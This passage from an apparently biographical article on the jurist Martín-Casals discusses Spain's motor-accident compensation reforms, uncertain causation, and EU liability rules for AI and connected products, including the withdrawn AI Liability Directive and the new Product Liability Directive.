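| Permanent injury, up to 6 points | −28% |
| Temporary injury only | +14% |
| All cases | +11% |

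The average payment for a death rose from €89,536 to €147,046. For the most serious injuries, the average payment per victim rose by 31%, which is a large improvement. Total payments for these injuries rose by 60%, but that figure overstates the generosity of the new tables because the number of victims also rose by 22%.

Lower compensation for people with slight injuries offset part of this. The Act compensates lasting effects of minor neck and back injuries, such as whiplash, only if a conclusive medical report proves them. The number of people compensated for permanent injuries of up to 6 points fell from 106,265 to 64,000, and most of the others received compensation only for a temporary injury. The commission replied that the legislature had intended this. Whether it was fair depends on how many of the old claims were genuine, which payment figures cannot show. The commission itself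 listed practical problems that made it difficult to claim for lasting effects in these cases.

It also recorded complaints that some insurers made offers by telephone, and that some supplied medical reports that contained little information or came from a doctor other than the one who had examined the victim. Lawsuits did not increase overall. Among insurers with 70% of the market, criminal proceedings fell from 42,286 in 2015 to 9,712 in 2016 after the abolition of the minor offences, while civil proceedings rose only from 24,390 to 29,852 and then declined. The commission inferred that more people were settling out of court, which is likely, although some may have dropped their claims.

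The evaluation was very favourable overall, and everyone who took part wanted to keep the system. But four of the eight members of the evaluation group, including its chair, had sat on the committee that drafted the Act, so this was partly a self-assessment. The involvement of both victims and insurers offers some protection against bias, as does the list of 50 improvements on which they agreed unanimously. They did not agree unanimously on the ceilings for expenses such as prostheses and home adaptation. This gap is important because a ceiling is hard to reconcile with the Act's principle of full compensation.

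### The 2025 reform

Parliament took up the proposals in BOE's *Ley 5/2025, de 24 de julio* (2025), a law that also changed the rules on insurance supervision and introduced compulsory insurance for light personal vehicles. In a talk to lawyers in Girona that October, *La reforma del barem 2015* (2025), Martín-Casals said the law contained all 50 proposals but came after an unnecessary delay of five years. He called it a second step that had not been possible in 2015 because some of the more innovative measures had caused too much fear.

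Several changes raise compensation for harm that was undervalued. Mild post-traumatic stress used to be worth 1 or 2 points and is now worth 4 to 10. For people who can no longer do their usual job, the law now assumes a 70% loss of income from age 45 to 55, up from 55%, and a 90% loss after that, up from 75%. Relatives can have up to twelve months of medical and psychological treatment paid for, up from six. The law also recognises the harm that a serious injury does to the sexual life of the victim's partner, though only the injured person can claim for it.

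Unpaid housework has its own tables for the first time. Under the old rules, someone who ran a household could claim no more than one month's amount for lost work during a temporary injury. The commission had warned that such limits might discriminate indirectly against women, and the new law removes this limit. It also changes how a dead person's income is divided among the survivors, so the shares in the example above belong to the 2015 rules.

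The law also addresses some of the complaints about insurers. An insurer that makes an offer without a final expert medical report can no longer produce one later in court. However, Martín-Casals does not mention any general removal of the ceilings on expenses in his summary.

An actuarial study put the extra cost at 3.23%, much less than the 11% rise of 2016. Martín-Casals concluded that the 2015 system had worked reasonably well and saw no reason why the new one would not. Spanish courts also use the tables as a guide in other injury cases.

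The amounts now follow consumer prices instead of the index used for pensions, as another of the agreed proposals recommended. The *Resolución de 3 de febrero de 2026* of the Dirección General de Seguros y Fondos de Pensiones (2026) accordingly set the 2026 increase at 2.9%.

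## Uncertain causation, AI liability and the Commission's expert group

Martín-Casals's work on causation deals with victims who cannot prove what harmed them, a common problem that arises before any compensation can be calculated. Proof became even harder when household products began to run on software and exchange data, and from 2018 he studied the same problem in connected devices and then in AI.

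### Proportional liability in Spain

The Principles let a court award part of the loss when the cause is uncertain. Martín-Casals was sceptical that Spanish law could do the same, writing in *Uncertain causation in tort law* (2016), a collection he edited with his Girona colleague Diego Papayannis.

His chapter and the one before it, by the French jurist Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, deal with mass litigation. Borghetti's example was the hepatitis B vaccine. Some people in France developed diseases of the nervous system after vaccination, and scientists could not establish whether the vaccine was the cause. Borghetti preferred a compensation fund, which could pay these people without proof of causation and without bending the rules of tort law.

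Martín-Casals saw the standard of proof, meaning how sure a judge must be before accepting a fact, as a key difficulty. In many of the countries that allow proportional liability, courts only require that a fact be more likely than not. Most continental courts traditionally require something close to certainty. A claimant whose case is 70% likely therefore recovers full damages in England but may recover nothing in Spain. A proportional rule would take away 30% of the English claimant's damages, but it would give the Spanish claimant 70% of a loss that now goes uncompensated. The change would be much bigger in Spain, because the rule would compensate many claimants whom judges now turn away.

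Martín-Casals helped to draft the Principles and later suggested that a Portuguese court could have used their proportional rule, so this scepticism is a little awkward. But a rule can be sensible in a model text and still be too large a change for judges to make without legislation. Belgium has since adopted proportional liability by statute.

### The silent smoke alarm

A conference in Münster in April 2018 covered liability for robots and the Internet of Things, the network of everyday devices that exchange data online. Martín-Casals's contribution, "Causation and Scope of Liability in the Internet of Things", appeared in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019). In their introduction to the book, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019) identified two main risks: some systems learn for themselves and become hard to predict, and some have so many layers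 and suppliers that it may be impossible to establish what caused the damage.

His chapter focuses on the second risk. To illustrate, suppose a connected smoke alarm fails to alert the owner's phone during a fire that does €100,000 of damage. A warning would have saved the house. Experts identify four possible causes: a faulty sensor fitted by the manufacturer (40% likely), a bad update from a separate software company (30%), a failure by the internet provider (10%), and an earlier update the owner neglected to install (20%). Assume each company would be liable if its part had failed.

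The chapter distinguishes general causation (whether a bad update of this kind can silence an alarm) from specific causation (whether it did so that day). An engineer can often answer the first question in a laboratory, but answering the second may depend on data that the device never stored or that only the software company can read.

It also contrasts all-or-nothing with proportional liability. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, the owner would get nothing, since no single explanation reaches 50%, although it is 80% likely that one of the companies was to blame. Under the Principles, the manufacturer would pay €40,000, the software company €30,000 and the internet provider €10,000, and the owner would bear the remaining €20,000. But the owner would have to pursue three companies, and would lose €30,000 if the software company were insolvent.

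Another option in the chapter is channelling, where the law directs the victim to one party, such as the manufacturer, who pays and then tries to recover from the others. The victim then doesn't have to find the cause, but the manufacturer may have to.

Even when the cause of harm is known, the scope of liability may be unclear. Suppose a hacker gets into a home network through an alarm's weak password and unlocks the front door for a burglar. The burglary would not have happened without the weak password, but a court must still decide whether the manufacturer should have foreseen it and whether the hacker's crime relieves the manufacturer of liability. Martín-Casals treated foreseeability and intervening acts as separate problems of the Internet of Things.

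The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products, gave little help with uncertain causation. Martín Casals explained in *Las propuestas de la Unión Europea para regular la responsabilidad civil* (2023) that the directive required the victim to prove the defect and the causal link but did not define causation. It left the method of proof to national law and had no rule for cases in which uncertainty systematically prevents proof.

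### The Commission's expert group

In March 2018 the European Commission set up an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. *The European Commission has launched a call for experts*, a notice from the European association of automotive suppliers (CLEPA), gives 30 April as the deadline for applications. The group had two formations. One advised on the Product Liability Directive. The other, the New Technologies Formation, examined whether liability law as a whole was adequate for AI, robots and connected devices, and was to recommend changes if it was not.

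The New Technologies Formation met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. The European Law Institute's *Wendehorst at the EC Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies* (2019) mentions draft reports on insurance, cybersecurity, redress and damages at the expert group's meetings in early 2019. The formation published its findings that November in the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019).

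Martín-Casals was not a member of the expert group. The annex to the report names 16 people, including Koch, his colleague in the European Group on Tort Law, and Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, the only member listed for Spain. It also lists a law firm and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid as institutional observers. His American Law Institute profile, which lists many of his other committees and study groups, does not mention the expert group either. Neither source suggests that he had a smaller role, such as a guest appearance at a meeting, but only the Commission's register and the minutes could settle this.

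His name could easily become attached to the group. The Münster conference took place less than three weeks before applications closed, and one of the book's editors, Dirk Staudenmayer, was a Commission official. Georg Borges, Ernst Karner, Koch and Gerald Spindler, who later became members of the group, also wrote chapters for the book.

### The experts' rules on causation

The experts kept the general rule that victims must prove what caused their harm (finding 25), but they thought courts could lighten this burden after weighing six factors (finding 26). These include how likely it is that the technology contributed to the harm, whether anyone can reconstruct what happened inside it, who can read its data, and how serious the harm is.

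One of their examples is a delivery robot that injures a pedestrian. The retailer may have skipped an update, or an employee may have overloaded the robot. A hacker may have manipulated it, or teenagers may have jumped on it. If the possible causes on the retailer's side are together much more likely than the others, the retailer has to prove that nothing on its side caused the accident.

Finding 26 resembles the flexible system of the Principles, but the experts weighed factors to decide who should have to prove causation, whereas the Principles use them to set the standard of care and the scope of liability. Finding 26 also differs from proportional liability, because a retailer that is otherwise liable and cannot disprove causation would normally pay for the whole injury.

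Finding 29 departs further from the Principles. It applies when companies cooperate to supply the parts of a "commercial and technological unit" and the victim can show that some part of it caused the damage, but not which one. Each company is then liable for the whole loss. If the manufacturer and the software company had marketed the smoke alarm together, they would probably form such a unit, but an ordinary internet provider would not be part of it. The owner could claim full compensation from either company, so it would matter much less if one were insolvent.

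But the owner would first have to prove that the failure lay somewhere in the unit. That is 70% likely, which is enough for an English judge but perhaps not for a Spanish one. The standard of proof that worried Martín-Casals in his work on proportional liability could therefore defeat this claim too.

In a footnote, the experts discussed the Principles' alternative, proportional liability. They thought it was fairer overall, but objected that the victim must collect from every possible wrongdoer and bear the risk that one of them cannot pay. They also feared that companies might split a product into separate components to obscure the cause of an accident. Companies that work together can agree in advance how to divide the cost, which a victim cannot do. This is a good argument for finding 29, although it is weaker when the companies do not work together.

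Another footnote, attached to finding 28, cites a 2004 comparative study of contributory negligence by Martín-Casals and Ulrich Magnus. The finding applies the same reasons for liability to causes on the victim's side. If two self-driving cars collide, for instance, the criteria that make one operator liable also help determine how much to reduce the other operator's claim. Martín-Casals and Magnus had described this correspondence as a blurred "mirror". The footnotes show that the experts knew his work and the Principles, but not that either shaped their conclusions.

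### His view of the Commission's proposals

Martín-Casals wrote in English about the early plans for the legislation in *An approach to some EU initiatives on the regulation of liability* (2022). In June 2023 he lectured on the subject to lawyers in Barcelona, and the lecture became the 2023 article.

Martín-Casals opens the article by complaining that, since ChatGPT became popular, newspapers had bombarded ordinary people with mostly catastrophic stories about the dangers of AI, as if the subject were new and nobody were doing anything about it. He wrote that they had hardly mentioned the EU's years of work on regulation. He was right about that work, as the European Parliament had asked for liability rules on robots and AI in February 2017. But none of the three laws he discussed was yet in force, so they still gave the public little protection.

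One of the three was the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and imposes safety duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It provides for fines but not compensation. The Commission proposed two directives on compensation in September 2022, and Martín-Casals compared them in detail.

| | AI Liability Directive | New Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Fault, under national law | A defect, under EU law |
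| Who could be liable | Anyone at fault, including users | Manufacturers and others in the supply chain |
| What it covered | AI systems | Movable goods, electricity and software, including AI |
| Harm | Any harm that national law compensates, including discrimination and invasion of privacy | Death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not where the property or data were used only for work |
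| National differences | Countries could protect victims better | Countries could not depart from its main rules |

The AI Liability Directive was the more cautious of the two. In 2020 the Parliament had wanted strict liability for high-risk AI, but the Commission proposed only to make fault easier to prove. A court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the company refused, the court would presume a breach of its duty of care unless the company proved otherwise. Martín-Casals asked why this should apply only to high-risk systems, since the difficulty of proof depends on how complex a system is, not how dangerous. He found a plausible reason in the AI Act, which required detailed records only for high-risk systems. The threat of disclosure would give companies another reason to keep these records.

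The directive's rebuttable presumption of causation, which a court would accept until the defendant disproved it, covered only the link between a company's fault and what the AI system did. The claimant would still have to prove that what the system did caused the harm. Suppose a company carelessly trains the smoke alarm's AI on poor data. The owner would have to prove the carelessness and show that the alarm's failure to warn caused the damage. The court could then presume that the poor data had affected the alarm, if that was reasonably likely. For a system that was not high-risk, the court could do so only if the owner would otherwise find it excessively difficult to prove that link.

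Martín-Casals warned Spanish lawyers not to confuse the words "reasonably likely" with proportional liability. The presumption would help establish causation, and the victim would then receive full compensation rather than a share based on probability.

He considered the presumption in the proposed Product Liability Directive much more powerful. If the victim proved a defect, and the harm was of a kind that such a defect normally causes, the court would presume the whole causal link. In the terms of his 2019 chapter, proof of general causation would be enough to presume specific causation. The court would also presume the defect itself if the manufacturer withheld evidence, the product broke a relevant safety rule, or the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

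This would largely resolve the smoke alarm case. An alarm that sends no warning during a fire has probably malfunctioned, and fire damage is the expected result. The owner would not need to find out whether the sensor or the update had failed, because the manufacturer is liable for both if the update was under its control. The manufacturer could still try to prove that the internet provider had caused the failure.

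The presumption would have been less useful if software did not count as a product. Under the 1985 directive, it was doubtful that software counted unless it came inside a physical object. The proposal treated software as a product however the customer received it, even as an online subscription, but excluded free and open-source software developed outside a business. Digital services that a product needs to work, such as traffic data for a navigation system, would count as components if the manufacturer controlled them.

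The new definition of a defect, a concept Solé Feliu had studied in his thesis under Martín-Casals, still depended on the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts would also consider cybersecurity and whether a product keeps learning after it is sold. Martín-Casals thought the Commission could perhaps have gone further. He suggested that an AI system that does worse than a person could be presumed defective, since developers intend these systems to do much better. If a self-driving van hit a cyclist whom an ordinary driver would have avoided, the manufacturer would then have to show that the van was not defective. The suggestion is attractive because it gives judges a familiar standard, though it is less helpful for tasks that no human performs.

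He objected that, under the proposal, only someone who had already sued could ask for evidence, so victims would have to sue before finding out whether they could win. He also thought the new protection for data would make little difference, because the largest losses are likely to fall on businesses. He was concerned, too, about what happens after a manufacturer has paid the victim, and wrote a separate chapter on this in 2023. National law would govern the manufacturer's claim against the software company, and the manufacturer would not have the presumptions that had helped the victim. It could therefore be held liable because it could not disprove causation, and then fail to recover from the software company because it could not prove causation.

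Manufacturers and insurers thought the two proposals went too far, while consumer organisations wanted them to go further. Martín-Casals saw them as an important step that put Europe back in the lead in making rules other countries might copy.

### The fate of the two directives

Only one of the proposals became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's rules, including its standard of proof. This matters most for victims of discrimination or invasion of privacy, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover these harms on their own. Martín-Casals had warned in 2023 that relying on national rules could lead to very different results across Europe.

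The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, in October 2024. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. If a smoke alarm sold in 2025 fails in 2028, its owner will not benefit from the new directive's presumptions.

The final text meets some of his objections. He had dismissed a proposal to let victims of slow-developing injuries claim for up to 15 years instead of ten, because diseases caused by asbestos can take much longer to appear. The limit is now 25 years. As he had wanted, the directive's articles also state that victims can claim for non-financial harm where national law allows it. The European Law Institute and other scholars had criticised the draft too, so it is impossible to say how much he influenced these changes. The directive does not meet his objections about evidence and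 claims between companies. Victims must sue before they can use the directive to obtain evidence, and a manufacturer that has paid compensation must still rely on national law to recover from the software company.
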